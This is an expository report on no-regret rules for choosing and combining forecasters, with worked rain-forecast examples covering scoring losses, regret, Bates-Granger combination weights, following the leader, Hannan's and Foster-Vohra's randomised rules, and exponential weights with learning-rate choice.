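# Choosing and combining forecasters by no-regret rules

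## Setting up the problem: forecasters, scores and regret

For each event in a long series, a user receives forecasts from several sources and must decide which source to follow or how much weight to give each one. A no-regret rule makes that decision using only the sources' past scores. It guarantees that, for any sequence of outcomes, the user's average score over a long run will be close to that of the source that turns out to have been best.

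A weather office that runs several computer models faces this task every morning, and a central bank that polls a panel of economists faces it every quarter. The theory goes back to work by James Hannan and David Blackwell in the 1950s. Information theorists later came to the same questions from data compression, and computer scientists from machine learning, so the literature uses different terms for the same ideas. Machine learning papers mostly call a source an "expert", even when it is a one-line formula. This report uses the plainer word *forecaster* for any member of the pool, whether a person, a statistical model or a fixed rule such as "always say 50%". The *selector* is the person or program that follows one forecaster or combines several.

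### One round

One cycle of forecasting and scoring is a *round*. Its steps come in a fixed order:

1. Every forecaster in the pool gives a forecast of the same event.
2. The selector, who knows all earlier forecasts, outcomes and scores, either adopts one of the new forecasts or blends several into one.
3. The outcome appears.
4. The selector scores every forecaster against the outcome, and scores the adopted or blended forecast in the same way.

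These steps don't depend on how the forecasters produce their numbers, so a physics simulation and a colleague with a hunch are treated the same way.

Step 4 also covers the forecasters the selector ignored, because a forecast can be scored once the outcome is known even if nobody used it. Some other repeated choices are harder because the results of the options not chosen stay unknown. In *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, Blum and Mansour give the example of a driver who learns how long the chosen road took but not how long the others would have taken. They call this the partial information model, whereas the four steps above follow the full information model.

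To be directly comparable, scores must also cover exactly the same situations, because some places and seasons are easier to predict than others (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005, *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*). A model that forecasts only in a season of settled weather, for example, will look better than one that works all year.

### Scoring a forecast

A *loss* is the score of one forecast against one outcome, and lower is better. Five losses are common in this field. In the table, y is the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for a dry day) and p is the forecaster's probability of rain.

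| Loss | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 0 for a right guess, 1 for a wrong one | "Rain" on a dry day costs 1 |
| Absolute | distance between p and y | 0.8 on a rainy day costs 0.2 |
| Squared, or Brier | (p − y)² | 0.8 on a rainy day costs 0.04 |
| Logarithmic | −ln(probability given to what happened) | 0.8 costs 0.22 on a rainy day and 1.61 on a dry one |
| Continuous ranked probability score | ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx | Even odds on 18 and 22 degrees cost 1 degree if the day reaches 22 |

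Zero-one loss suits yes-or-no forecasts. *Universal Prediction of Individual Sequences* (Feder, Merhav and Gutman, 1992) averages it to get the fraction of rounds in which a predictor errs. If a selector says "rain" at random with probability p, the chance of a mistake is |p − y|, where y is the outcome, and this is the absolute loss of p. Absolute loss is therefore the expected zero-one loss of a randomised guess, so results about one carry over to the other.

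Logarithmic loss has no upper bound. A forecaster who gives rain a probability of zero has an infinite loss if it rains, and the total stays infinite however good the later forecasts are. Many of the standard guarantees require every loss to lie between 0 and 1, so they do not apply directly to logarithmic loss.

The last loss in the table is for quantities such as temperature, where the forecast is a probability distribution. F(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to an outcome of x or less, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome was x or less and 0 otherwise. At each threshold x, the squared difference between the two is the Brier loss for the event that the outcome is x or less, and the integral adds up these losses over all thresholds. If the forecast is a single number, the score reduces to the absolute error. In the example, a forecast of exactly 20 degrees would have had a loss of 2.

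Not every loss rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 0.7. Under squared loss, reporting 0.7 brings an expected loss of 0.21, and exaggerating to 1 brings 0.30, so the honest report is better. Under absolute loss the honest report costs 0.42 on average and the exaggeration still costs 0.30. A loss under which the true belief always has the lowest expected loss is *proper*, a condition that Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace back to the meteorologist Glenn Brier's 1950 search for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play. The squared, logarithmic and continuous ranked losses are all proper. (Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, so that higher is better; most of the recent literature has the sign the other way round.)

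Waghmare and Ziegel note that two proper losses can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. A selector therefore has to choose among proper losses before comparing forecasters, and the right choice depends on whether they care more about rare, confident misses or about performance on a typical day.

### Six days, three forecasters

Three forecasters give the probability of rain on six days. A is decent throughout, B always gives 0.5, and C starts badly and then does very well. The last column is the *simple average*, which gives every forecaster equal weight. Squared losses are in brackets.

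| Day | Outcome | A | B | C | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 (0.04) | 0.5 (0.25) | 0.2 (0.64) | 0.500 (0.250) |
| 2 | 0 | 0.3 (0.09) | 0.5 (0.25) | 0.6 (0.36) | 0.467 (0.218) |
| 3 | 1 | 0.7 (0.09) | 0.5 (0.25) | 0.9 (0.01) | 0.700 (0.090) |
| 4 | 1 | 0.6 (0.16) | 0.5 (0.25) | 0.9 (0.01) | 0.667 (0.111) |
| 5 | 0 | 0.4 (0.16) | 0.5 (0.25) | 0.1 (0.01) | 0.333 (0.111) |
| 6 | 1 | 0.9 (0.01) | 0.5 (0.25) | 0.9 (0.01) | 0.767 (0.054) |
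| **Total** | | **0.55** | **1.50** | **1.04** | **0.834** |

The *total loss* of a forecaster is the sum of its losses over all rounds so far. A has the lowest total squared loss, 0.55. The comparison depends on the choice of loss. C's total squared loss is nearly twice A's, but their total absolute losses are almost equal, at 1.8 and 1.7, because squaring gives more weight to C's two bad days.

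*Regret* is the selector's total loss minus the total loss of the best forecaster in hindsight. With T rounds and N forecasters,

R = L(selector) − min over i of L(i), for i = 1, …, N,

where each L is a total over the T rounds. A selector who used the simple average on all six days has a regret of 0.834 − 0.55 = 0.284, or about 0.047 a day. One who stuck with C has a regret of 0.49. Following A throughout would have meant no regret, but on the first morning nobody had any reason to pick A.

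The best forecaster in hindsight can change as more days are scored. Four more days like the fifth would bring A's total to 1.19 and C's to 1.08, and the selector's regret would then be measured against C.

We compare the selector with the best single forecaster because no rule can guarantee to come close to the best sequence of picks, as Blum and Mansour prove. In our example, someone who followed A for two days and then switched to C would have lost only 0.17. For the proof, suppose that in every round the forecaster to whom the selector gives the least weight has a loss of 0 and all the others have a loss of 1. The smallest of N weights is at most 1/N, so the selector loses at least 1 − 1/N in each round. The perfect sequence of picks loses nothing, so the regret against it after T rounds is at least T(1 − 1/N). With three forecasters, that is two thirds of the maximum possible loss. The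 set of alternatives against which a selector measures regret is called the *comparison class*, and if it is too rich, no rule can guarantee low regret. The standard class is the single forecasters in the pool, but some rules can also handle somewhat larger classes, such as sequences with only a few switches.

### Individual sequences

This arithmetic does not depend on where the outcomes came from. An *individual sequence* is a sequence of outcomes taken as given, with no assumption that chance or any model produced it. *Universal Prediction* (Merhav and Feder, 1998) compares this approach with the more familiar probabilistic one, in which a random process generates the outcomes and a good method has a low expected loss.

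Without a random process there is no expected loss to minimise, and no rule can guarantee a low total loss. If the outcome each day happens to be whichever of 0 and 1 lies farther from the selector's forecast, the selector's squared loss is at least 0.25 every day, so the selector does no better than B, who knows nothing. No assumption rules out such a sequence, so any guarantee that covers all sequences has to be relative to the losses of other forecasters. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, in *On prediction of individual sequences*, set the goal of making almost as few mistakes as the best expert in a fixed set. Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth (1998), in *Sequential Prediction of Individual Sequences Under General Loss Functions*, extend this goal from counting mistakes to general losses.

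A *no-regret rule* is one whose regret divided by the number of rounds tends to zero, or below, on every sequence. The name is a little misleading, since total regret may keep growing. If total regret is 10 after 100 rounds and 100 after 10,000 rounds, regret per round has still fallen from 0.1 to 0.01. A selector using such a rule does badly on the hostile sequence above, but the rule guarantees only that no forecaster in the pool does much better in the long run.

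That is also its main weakness. Without A and C in the pool, the selector can only follow B. Its regret is then zero, but its total loss is 1.50, nearly three times A's. A no-regret rule protects the selector from choosing badly within the pool, but it doesn't help if all the forecasters in the pool are bad. Low regret is therefore not evidence that the forecasts are good, and reporting it means little without also reporting the losses.

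Regret can also be negative. A blend of 87% A and 13% C would have lost 0.538 over the six days, slightly less than A alone. This blend is the *best fixed mixture*, the one whose constant weights would have done best in hindsight, and it is a harder benchmark than the best single forecaster.

### The older approach: weights from error variances

Statisticians and economists had been combining forecasts by other methods. In 1963 G. A. Barnard compared two methods of forecasting airline passenger miles, exponential smoothing and the then new Box-Jenkins procedure, and found Box-Jenkins the better. Granger (2001), in *Combining Forecasts*, a review first published in 1989, reports that the plain average of the two beat both, although the natural conclusion from the comparison would have been to keep only Box-Jenkins. Liu and Vasnev (2026), in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, reprint the monthly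 errors for 1953. The mean squared error was 196 for smoothing, 188 for Box-Jenkins and 150 for the average. In July, for example, smoothing missed by −24 and Box-Jenkins by +10, so the errors partly cancelled and the average missed by only −7.

Bates and Granger (1969), in *The Combination of Forecasts*, took up the next question, whether unequal weights would do better still. Their case against discarding the worse forecast is that it nearly always holds some independent information, either because it draws on variables that the other forecast ignores or because it assumes a different relationship between the same variables. Their weights come from the sizes of the past errors and from how far the errors move together. As Clements (2017), in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger's Contributions to Forecasting*, sets it out, let σ₁² and σ₂² be the expected squared errors of two unbiased forecasts and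 ρ the correlation between their errors. The weight on the second forecast that minimises the expected squared error of the blend is

λ = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂),

and the first forecast gets 1 − λ. The weights add to one so that a blend of unbiased forecasts is itself unbiased. If the two are equally accurate, λ is one half and the expected squared error of the blend is σ²(1 + ρ)/2: a correlation of 0.5 cuts it by a quarter, and only perfectly correlated errors leave no gain at all. When accuracy differs, even a clearly inferior forecast usually earns some weight. Wallis (2011), in *Combining Forecasts*, gives the exception, which is that nothing can improve a forecast that is already optimal. In the airline case the formula, fed with the twelve errors, puts 0.525 on Box-Jenkins and yields a mean squared error of 149.9. The equal split had already reached 150.

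For more than two forecasters, the same idea needs every error variance and covariance, which makes 55 numbers for a pool of ten. Nobody knows these numbers, so the user has to estimate them from past errors and assume that they won't change. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) state in *Forecast combinations* that the "optimal" weights depend on the individual forecasts being unbiased and their error variances staying consistent over time.

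The six-day example violates the second condition badly. Estimating λ for A and C from the first two days gives C a weight of −0.47 and A a weight of 1.47. Estimating it from the last four days gives C a weight of 1.36. A selector who kept the early weights would have lost 0.748 over days 3 to 6, against 0.42 for A and 0.04 for C. Two days are far too few for such an estimate, and a sensible user would at least rule out negative weights, but that would have meant following A alone, which lost more than C over those four days.

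The same problem arises with longer records. Clements revisits another of Bates and Granger's examples, an output index for the gas, electricity and water sector from 1950 to 1965. A linear trend forecast had a total squared error of 263.3, and an exponential one had 84.4. Combining them with a weight of 0.16 on the linear trend lowered the total squared error to 78.8, but that weight came from the full set of errors, which no forecaster had at the time. From about 1961 the linear trend fell further behind actual output. Once each forecast had been adjusted for its own average past error, the best weight on the linear trend was −0.22, so even the sign of the weight depended on how one treated a drift in the errors. Bates and Granger knew that relative performance may change, and Clements notes that they proposed several ways to let the weights vary over time.

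No-regret rules drop the stability assumption. They need each forecaster's losses but no correlations, and their guarantee holds for any sequence, including the six-day one. Their target is more modest, though. On the airline data, a rule that only matches the best single forecaster would have a target of 188, while the classical weights achieve 150 when their conditions hold. Someone with a long record and a steady process has good reason to prefer Bates and Granger's method, although in practice estimated weights often do worse than the simple average. The case for no-regret rules is strongest when the record is short or the forecasters' relative performance changes over time.

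### The selector's decisions

A selector who goes the no-regret way has a series of decisions to make, roughly in this order:

1. Whether to follow one forecaster at a time, and how to use chance in picking that forecaster so that an unlucky sequence of outcomes cannot defeat the choice.
2. How to spread weight over many forecasters, and how fast the weights should react to new losses.
3. What to put in the pool when no ready-made forecasters exist. Simple rules that look only at the last few outcomes can fill it.
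4. Whether to average the forecasts instead of selecting among them.
5. Whether to correct a forecaster whose errors follow a pattern, as well as deciding how far to rely on it.
6. What to do when the best forecaster changes, when a forecast is missing, or when the score arrives late.
7. How to proceed if only some of the scores come back, or if the forecasters know that they are competing for the selector's choice.
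8. Whether the chosen rule beats the simple average on the selector's own data.

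## Picking one forecaster at random: the Foster and Vohra rule

The simplest way to use past scores is *following the leader*, where the selector adopts each round the forecast of whichever forecaster has the lowest total loss so far. This works as well as any rule could on the six days of the rain example, because A has the lowest total from the first evening on. The selector therefore follows A from day 2, and any regret comes from day 1, when no forecaster has a record.

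Game theorists call the same idea fictitious play. Foster and Vohra (1997), in *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium*, credit it to George Brown, who proposed in 1951 that each player should count how often the opponent has made each move and choose the best reply to those frequencies. Julia Robinson proved the same year that if both players do this in a two-person game where one side's gain is the other's loss, it leads to an equilibrium. A selector can't rely on that result, because the outcomes may follow any pattern.

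### Where following the leader fails

Suppose it rains every second day. Forecaster D gives rain a 50% chance on day 1 and says "rain" every day after that. Forecaster E always says "dry". The table shows their total absolute losses each morning and the leader's loss that day.

| Day | Outcome | D's total that morning | E's total that morning | Leader | Leader's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dry | 0 | 0 | none | – |
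| 2 | rain | 0.5 | 0 | E | 1 |
| 3 | dry | 0.5 | 1 | D | 1 |
| 4 | rain | 1.5 | 1 | E | 1 |
| 5 | dry | 1.5 | 2 | D | 1 |
| 6 | rain | 2.5 | 2 | E | 1 |

The selector always switches to a forecaster just before that forecaster's bad day. After 1,000 days the selector has lost at least 999, while D has lost only 499.5. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's standard textbook, *Prediction, Learning, and Games* (2006), gives a similar sequence, but its two forecasters start level, and the selector loses nearly every round only if ties go to the wrong one. The half-point difference on day 1 prevents ties here.

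Following the leader can have large regret only if the leader changes often. One of the book's exercises shows that if all losses lie between 0 and 1, the regret is at most the number of times the leader changes. Imagine a second selector who sees each day's scores in advance and always picks the forecaster who will be leading that evening. This selector never loses more in total than the best forecaster. Suppose that is true up to the second-last evening. The selector has then lost no more than any forecaster, including the one who will lead at the end. On the last day the selector picks that final leader and takes the same loss, so its total is still no more than the final leader's. The ordinary follower makes the same picks as this selector except on days when the lead changes, and on each of those days it loses at most 1 more.

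So following the leader is sensible when the lead rarely changes. If it changes five times in 1,000 rounds, the regret is at most six, counting the blind first pick, which is less than any guarantee below. But nobody knows beforehand how often the lead will change.

### No deterministic rule escapes

A selector that noticed it rains every second day would do well on this sequence, but another sequence would defeat it. The same is true of any deterministic rule, meaning one where the past forecasts and outcomes determine the next pick. Suppose the pool consists of "always rain" and "always dry", with zero-one loss. Each morning the rule's pick is already determined, so we can choose the outcome to be the opposite of the picked forecast. The selector is then wrong in all T rounds. Exactly one of the two forecasters is wrong in each round, so their mistakes add up to T, and the better one makes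 at most T/2. The selector's regret is therefore at least T/2, which is at least one half per round.

Li (2008), in *Strategies in Repeated Games*, traces this observation to a 1967 paper by Thomas Cover. Anyone who knows the rule can work out the whole sequence before the first day, so the weather does not have to react to the selector's choices. The sequence is an ordinary individual sequence, and a guarantee for all sequences has to cover it.

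The argument doesn't depend on zero-one loss either. Suppose one forecaster always gives rain a 90% chance, the other always gives it 10%, and the selector has to adopt one of the two forecasts. If the outcomes are built in the same way, the selector's squared loss is 0.81 every day. The two forecasters' losses add up to 0.82 a day, so the better one averages at most 0.41. The selector does badly because it has to commit to one forecaster by a predictable method.

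### What a random pick changes

If the selector draws the forecaster at random, with probability pᵢ for forecaster i, the expected loss in a round with outcome y is

ℓ(p, y) = p₁ℓ(1, y) + p₂ℓ(2, y) + … + p_N ℓ(N, y),

where ℓ(i, y) is the loss of forecaster i. This is a weighted average of the forecasters' losses, linear in the probabilities.

If the selector is deterministic, an adversary can give a loss of 1 to the forecaster the selector is about to pick and 0 to the others, so the selector also loses 1. If the selector instead picks that forecaster with probability 0.6, the same loss adds 0.6 to the selector's expected loss but still adds 1 to the forecaster's total. The selector can then lower that forecaster's probability, so that another loss of 1 adds less to the selector's expected loss.

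Choosing between "always rain" and "always dry" by tossing a fair coin every day gives T/2 expected mistakes on every sequence. If it rains every day, "always rain" makes no mistakes, so the expected regret is again T/2. The probabilities therefore have to depend on the forecasters' past mistakes, but change gradually, so that a small change in the totals never makes the selector switch forecasters with certainty.

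All of this requires that a round's outcome not depend on that round's draw, though it may depend on the rule, the probabilities and all earlier picks. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi distinguish sequences fixed in advance, a reasonable assumption for weather, from sequences in which outcomes may depend on the selector's earlier picks, as in a stock market or a game. A guarantee on expected regret for the first kind also holds for the second if the selector's probabilities depend only on past outcomes and not on which forecasters the selector drew.

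A regret guarantee is less useful when the choice of forecaster affects the outcomes, because regret compares the selector's loss with what each forecaster lost on the outcomes that actually occurred. If a large fund's trades move prices, for example, following one forecaster from the start would have led to different prices, and the comparison ignores that.

The guarantee no longer holds when the outcome can react to the current draw. Lugosi, in *online learning with structured experts*, gives an example with two options, where whichever one the selector has just picked gets a loss of 1 and the other gets 0. This would happen with two suppliers that each deliver late whenever they win the order. The selector loses T, while the two options' totals again add up to T, so the better option loses at most T/2 and the regret is at least T/2 whatever the probabilities. The guarantee can also fail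 if somebody who influences the outcome can predict the draw, for instance because the selector's random-number generator has a known starting value.

### Blackwell's and Hannan's solutions

David Blackwell in 1956 and James Hannan in 1957, working independently on repeated games, found the first rules that meet the requirement. Li calls it remarkable that two strategies with very different structures both make average regret shrink in proportion to 1/√T on every sequence.

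Hannan's method is the closer of the two to following the leader. In every round the selector adds a random number to each forecaster's total loss and follows whoever then has the lowest total. In the version that Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi analyse, the random numbers are uniform between 0 and some limit Δ, and the selector draws new ones every round. The expected regret is then at most

Δ + TN/Δ.

The two terms come from the same comparison with a foresighted selector, who this time sees the day's losses but is also subject to the noise. Because of the noise, the foresighted selector's total loss can exceed the best forecaster's by up to Δ. The real selector's pick differs from the foresighted one's only if the day's losses change who leads after the noise is added. Since no loss exceeds 1 and the noise is spread over a range of Δ, the chance of that is at most N/Δ a day. Increasing Δ makes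 the first term larger and the second smaller, and the bound is smallest at Δ = √(TN), where it equals 2√(TN). With two forecasters and 1,000 days, the noise ranges up to about 45 and the bound is about 89.

On the alternating weather, the method does much better than its bound. The totals of D and E never differ by more than half a point, which is small compared with noise of up to 45, so the selector picks the leader with probability about 0.511 instead of 1. Its expected total loss over 1,000 days is about 511, compared with 499.5 for D and at least 999 for following the leader.

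The selector needs to know T to set Δ. If T is unknown, the limit can grow as √(tN), where t is the current round, and the bound rises by a factor of √2. A large pool is a bigger problem. With 100 forecasters and 1,000 rounds the bound is 632, which is a weak guarantee. Noise with a two-sided exponential distribution improves the bound, which then depends on the number of forecasters only through its logarithm.

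Blackwell's procedure is related to rules that work directly from the regrets. In the simplest, the selector picks each forecaster with probability proportional to the regret against that forecaster, and ignores forecasters while their regret is negative, meaning they have done worse than the selector. Suppose the selector's expected losses so far total 10, and three forecasters have totals of 7, 9 and 12. The regrets are 3, 1 and −2, so the probabilities are three quarters, one quarter and zero.

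Both methods lead to what game theorists now call Hannan consistency, meaning that with probability 1 the average regret does not stay above zero in the long run. The name came decades after Hannan's 1957 paper. In *A Conversation with James Hannan*, Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010), both colleagues of Hannan at Michigan State University, suggest that it may date from 2001, and they attribute the paper's long neglect partly to its cryptic style and notation. Hannan had been an army weather forecaster in the Second World War. At one base the staff searched old records for days that resembled the current one and forecast whatever had usually come next. Hannan agreed with the interviewers that this was something like play against the past.

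### The 1993 rule

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra applied the idea to choosing among forecasts. In *A Randomization Rule for Selecting Forecasts* (*Operations Research*, 1993), they propose a random strategy for selecting or combining forecasts. They describe the strategy as simple and easy to implement, and its result as "better than the forecasts used to produce it", in a sense that the paper makes precise.

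Gilliland and Ramamoorthi class both this rule and the method of Feder, Merhav and Gutman as unrecognised Hannan strategies. By their definition, a player using a Hannan strategy plays a smoothed version of the best reply to the record so far. For a selector, this means following the leader but randomizing to avoid sudden switches. Li's thesis, which Gilliland supervised, also lists Foster and Vohra's 1993 paper among those whose results appear in Hannan's work or follow directly from it.

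A selection from a set of forecasts can be better than the forecasts themselves in that it is more reliable across sequences. The best forecaster on one sequence can be far from the best on another, so a user who commits to one in advance risks choosing the wrong one. A selector with the Hannan property ends up with an average loss close to that of the best forecaster on every sequence, and as a rule no individual forecaster can match that. On any one sequence, the selector may well do slightly worse than the best forecaster.

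The rule's more practical attraction in 1993 was that, unlike the classical weights, it required no assumptions about the distribution of the event or about the distribution and stability of the forecasters' errors. The same issue of the journal carries a *Comment on "A Randomization Rule for Selecting Forecasts"*.

Two years before this paper, Foster (1991), in *Prediction in the Worst Case*, constructed a predictor that does at least as well in squared error as every member of a given countable set of predictors. Foster and Vohra later used randomisation to produce calibrated forecasts, meaning, for example, that it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain.

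Foster and Vohra (1999), in *Regret in the On-Line Decision Problem*, survey the general form of the problem, which need not involve forecasts. In each period someone must make a decision without any knowledge, "even probabilistic", of what the state of the world will be, and the payoff depends on both the decision and the state. Choosing a forecaster fits this description if the decision is whom to follow and the state is the day's outcome together with all the forecasts. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi make the same translation formally, treating each forecaster as an action whose loss is the loss of that forecaster's forecast. The same rule can also choose among suppliers or routes that make no forecasts, provided that the selector later learns the loss each option would have brought.

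### Expected and realised loss

The bounds above limit expected regret, which is an average over the selector's random draws. A selector makes only one series of draws, so its actual regret may be higher than this average.

In each round, the difference between the realised loss and the expected loss is zero on average, given everything that happened before. Lucky and unlucky draws therefore partly cancel, and the accumulated difference grows roughly like the square root of the number of rounds. For losses between 0 and 1, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi show that with probability at least 1 − δ,

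realised total loss ≤ expected total loss + √((T/2) ln(1/δ)).

With T = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the last term is √(500 × 2.996) = 38.7, so with 95% confidence, luck adds at most about 39 to the total, or 0.039 a round. The table compares this with the best general bound on expected regret for three forecasters, a bound that exponential weights achieve.

| Rounds | Bound on expected regret | Allowance for luck (95%) | Sum per round |
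|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.4 | 12.2 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 23.4 | 38.7 | 0.062 |
| 10,000 | 74.1 | 122.4 | 0.020 |

For a pool this small, luck is the larger of the two terms at every length. Over 100 rounds the guarantee is weak. It allows a realised regret of 0.20 a round, which on a scale from 0 to 1 could easily be the whole difference between a good forecaster and a poor one. A selector who decides once a month would need more than 80 years to reach 1,000 rounds.

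The allowance of 39 is conservative because the formula has to hold for any pattern of losses. A selector who tosses a fair coin each day between "always rain" and "always dry" for 1,000 days makes 500 mistakes on average, with a standard deviation of about 16, and exceeds that average by more than about 26 only one time in twenty. A sharper inequality in the same book gives a smaller allowance when the forecasters are good, about 20 if the expected total loss over the 1,000 rounds is only 50.

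A report on a trial of such a rule should give both the realised and the expected loss, because a low realised loss in one run may owe a lot to lucky draws. The expected loss is the better measure of the rule because it leaves out that luck. It is easy to calculate afterwards, since the selection probabilities and the losses of all the forecasters are known for every round.

### When to pick and when to blend

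Some decisions don't allow a compromise. A ship can take only one route, and a town either evacuates or stays. Likewise, a yes-or-no forecast under zero-one loss must be either "rain" or "dry". In these cases, only a randomised rule can give a guarantee that holds for every sequence.

Picking at random can mean changing forecasters often. On the alternating weather, a selector who draws fresh noise every day changes about every second day. This doesn't matter with weather forecasts, but it may be expensive with suppliers. Lugosi describes a remedy by Devroye, Lugosi and Neu, in which the selector adds a new coin flip to each forecaster's running total every round and leaves the old flips in place. The noise then changes gradually, and so does the lead. With two forecasters and 1,000 rounds, the expected number of changes is at most about 212. The guarantee on regret is much weaker, 424 instead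 of 89, so at this length the method makes sense only if changes are very expensive.

If the forecasts are numbers and the user can act on any number in between, it is usually better to average them, using the selection probabilities as weights, than to pick one at random. Suppose two forecasters give rain a 20% and an 80% chance, the selector gives them equal weight, and it rains. Picking one at random has an expected squared loss of (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34, while the average forecast, 50%, has a loss of 0.25. For any convex loss, which includes the absolute, squared and logarithmic losses, the average never loses more than the random pick does in expectation, and its loss doesn't depend on which forecaster is drawn.

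## Weighting many forecasters and setting the learning rate

Under *exponential weights*, each forecaster's weight is proportional to exp(−η × total past loss), where the *learning rate* η sets how fast the weights react to losses. For 100 forecasters and 1,000 rounds, this rule has a regret bound of 48, compared with 632 for Hannan's noise rule.

### The algorithm

The rule needs N forecasters, losses between 0 and 1, and a value of η.

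1. Before the first round, set every forecaster's total loss Lᵢ to zero.
2. Compute exp(−ηLᵢ) for each forecaster and divide it by the sum over all forecasters. The results pᵢ are the weights, and they add up to one.
3. Draw one forecaster with probabilities pᵢ, or forecast the weighted average.
4. When the outcome is known, add each forecaster's new loss to its total and return to step 2.

Multiplying each old weight by exp(−η × latest loss) and rescaling gives the same result, so the selector only has to store the current weights. In a program, it is safer to store the totals and subtract the smallest one from all of them before step 2. Subtracting doesn't change the weights, and without it a total of several thousand can give an exponential so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

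The table applies the rule to the six days of rain forecasts, with squared loss and η = 1.21. The formula in the next part gives this rate for three forecasters and six rounds.

| Day | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Blend | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.433 | 0.187 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.671 | 0.108 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.633 | 0.135 |
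| 5 | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.353 | 0.125 |
| 6 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.814 | 0.034 |

The total loss is 0.840, slightly worse than the simple average's 0.834. Two bad days had cut C's weight to 0.18 just as its good run began. Six rounds are too few for the weights to help much. The guarantee doesn't help either, because it allows a regret of 1.82, which is more than the total loss of any of the three forecasters.

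The idea grew out of an easier problem, which Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi use to introduce the subject. Suppose each forecast is "rain" or "dry" and one unknown forecaster among N never errs. The selector can then follow the majority of those who have been right every time. Each mistake by the selector eliminates at least half of them, so the selector makes at most log₂N mistakes, or three with ten forecasters. If nobody is perfect, elimination can remove every forecaster, so the selector can instead multiply a forecaster's weight by a factor β below 1 after each mistake. With β = ½ and a weighted majority vote, the selector makes at most about 2.4 × (m + log₂N) mistakes, where m is the number made by the best forecaster.

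Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth developed this "weighted majority" method, and Volodya Vovk published a version with exponential weights in 1990. The factor 2.4 comes from voting. Blum and Mansour show that if the selector instead draws a forecaster at random by weight, the factor can be as close to 1 as the selector likes. Neither Vovk nor Littlestone and Warmuth explicitly bounded the difference between the selector's loss and the best forecaster's. *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1995) gives such a bound and a formula for the learning rate. Its 1993 conference version also shows that, after a loss ℓ, multiplying a forecaster's weight by any factor between β^ℓ and 1 − (1 − β)ℓ gives the same guarantee. The lower end is the exponential update, with β = exp(−η).

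### Why the regret stays small

The proof follows one quantity, the sum of the unscaled weights after t rounds:

W(t) = exp(−ηL₁) + exp(−ηL₂) + … + exp(−ηL_N), with W(0) = N.

The sum can't be smaller than any of its terms, including the best forecaster's. If L\* is that forecaster's total loss after T rounds, then

ln(W(T)/W(0)) ≥ −ηL\* − ln N.

For the other direction, consider a single round. The ratio of the new sum to the old one is the weighted average of exp(−ηℓᵢ), where ℓᵢ is forecaster i's loss in that round. An inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding states that for losses between 0 and 1, the logarithm of this average is at most −η × (weighted average loss) + η²/8. The 8 comes from the fact that a number between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most ¼, which enters the formula multiplied by η²/2. Adding up all T rounds gives

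ln(W(T)/W(0)) ≤ −ηL + η²T/8,

where L is the total of the weighted average losses. Putting the two inequalities together and dividing by η,

L − L\* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

L is the expected total loss from picking one forecaster at random each round, with probability proportional to weight. If the loss is convex, the blend's total loss is never more than L, so the bound holds for the blend too. The proof assumes nothing about the outcomes except that every loss lies between 0 and 1.

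The term (ln N)/η is the cost of starting from equal weights, and it shrinks as the rate rises. The term ηT/8 is the cost of reacting to losses that may turn out to be noise, and it grows with the rate. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

η = √(8 ln N / T), where the bound is √((T/2) ln N).

For 1,000 rounds this gives:

| Forecasters | η | Bound on regret | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|
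| 10 | 0.136 | 33.9 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.192 | 48.0 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 0.235 | 58.8 | 0.059 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.332 | 83.1 | 0.083 |

Increasing the number of forecasters from 10 to 1,000 raises the regret bound by only 73%, because weights change by multiplication. If all the others have equal totals, the best forecaster in a pool of ten holds half the weight once it leads by ln 9/0.136, or about 16 points. In a pool of 1,000, it starts with a thousandth of the weight instead of a tenth, but at the higher learning rate it needs a lead of only about 29 points.

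The regret bound for a large pool is often lower still, because many of its forecasters resemble each other. If 1,000 forecasters consist of ten different ones, each copied 100 times, the sum W(T) contains 100 terms as large as the best one, and ln 1,000 in the bound becomes ln 10. The same argument works without copies for regret against the 100th best forecaster instead of the best. *Continuous Prediction with Experts' Advice* (2022) studies this weaker target, called quantile regret.

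The learning rate η also doesn't need to be exact. Setting it c times too large or too small multiplies the regret bound by (c + 1/c)/2, which is 1.25 when η is off by a factor of two and about 5 when it is off by a factor of ten.

### Rates that are too low or too high

With η near zero, every weight stays near 1/N, which is the simple average. With a very large η, nearly all the weight goes to the forecaster with the lowest total loss, which is following the leader. The next table shows how much the choice of η affects the regret of a selector who picks a forecaster at random according to the weights, on two invented sequences of 1,000 rounds. In the first, one forecaster in a pool of ten has a loss 0.05 lower than the other nine in every round. The second is the alternating weather on which following the leader fails, with forecasters D and E.

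| η | Rounds until the better forecaster has half the weight | Regret, one steadily better | Regret, alternating weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4,394 | 43.7 | 1.5 |
| 0.136 | 324 | 16.9 | 17.2 |
| 1 | 44 | 2.3 | 122.6 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.25 | 493.1 |

The simple average would have had a regret of 45 on the steady sequence, so a rate of 0.01 hardly improves on it. Each extreme rate does very well on one sequence and very badly on the other. The rate from the formula is not the best on either sequence, but it is the only one that keeps both regrets below 20.

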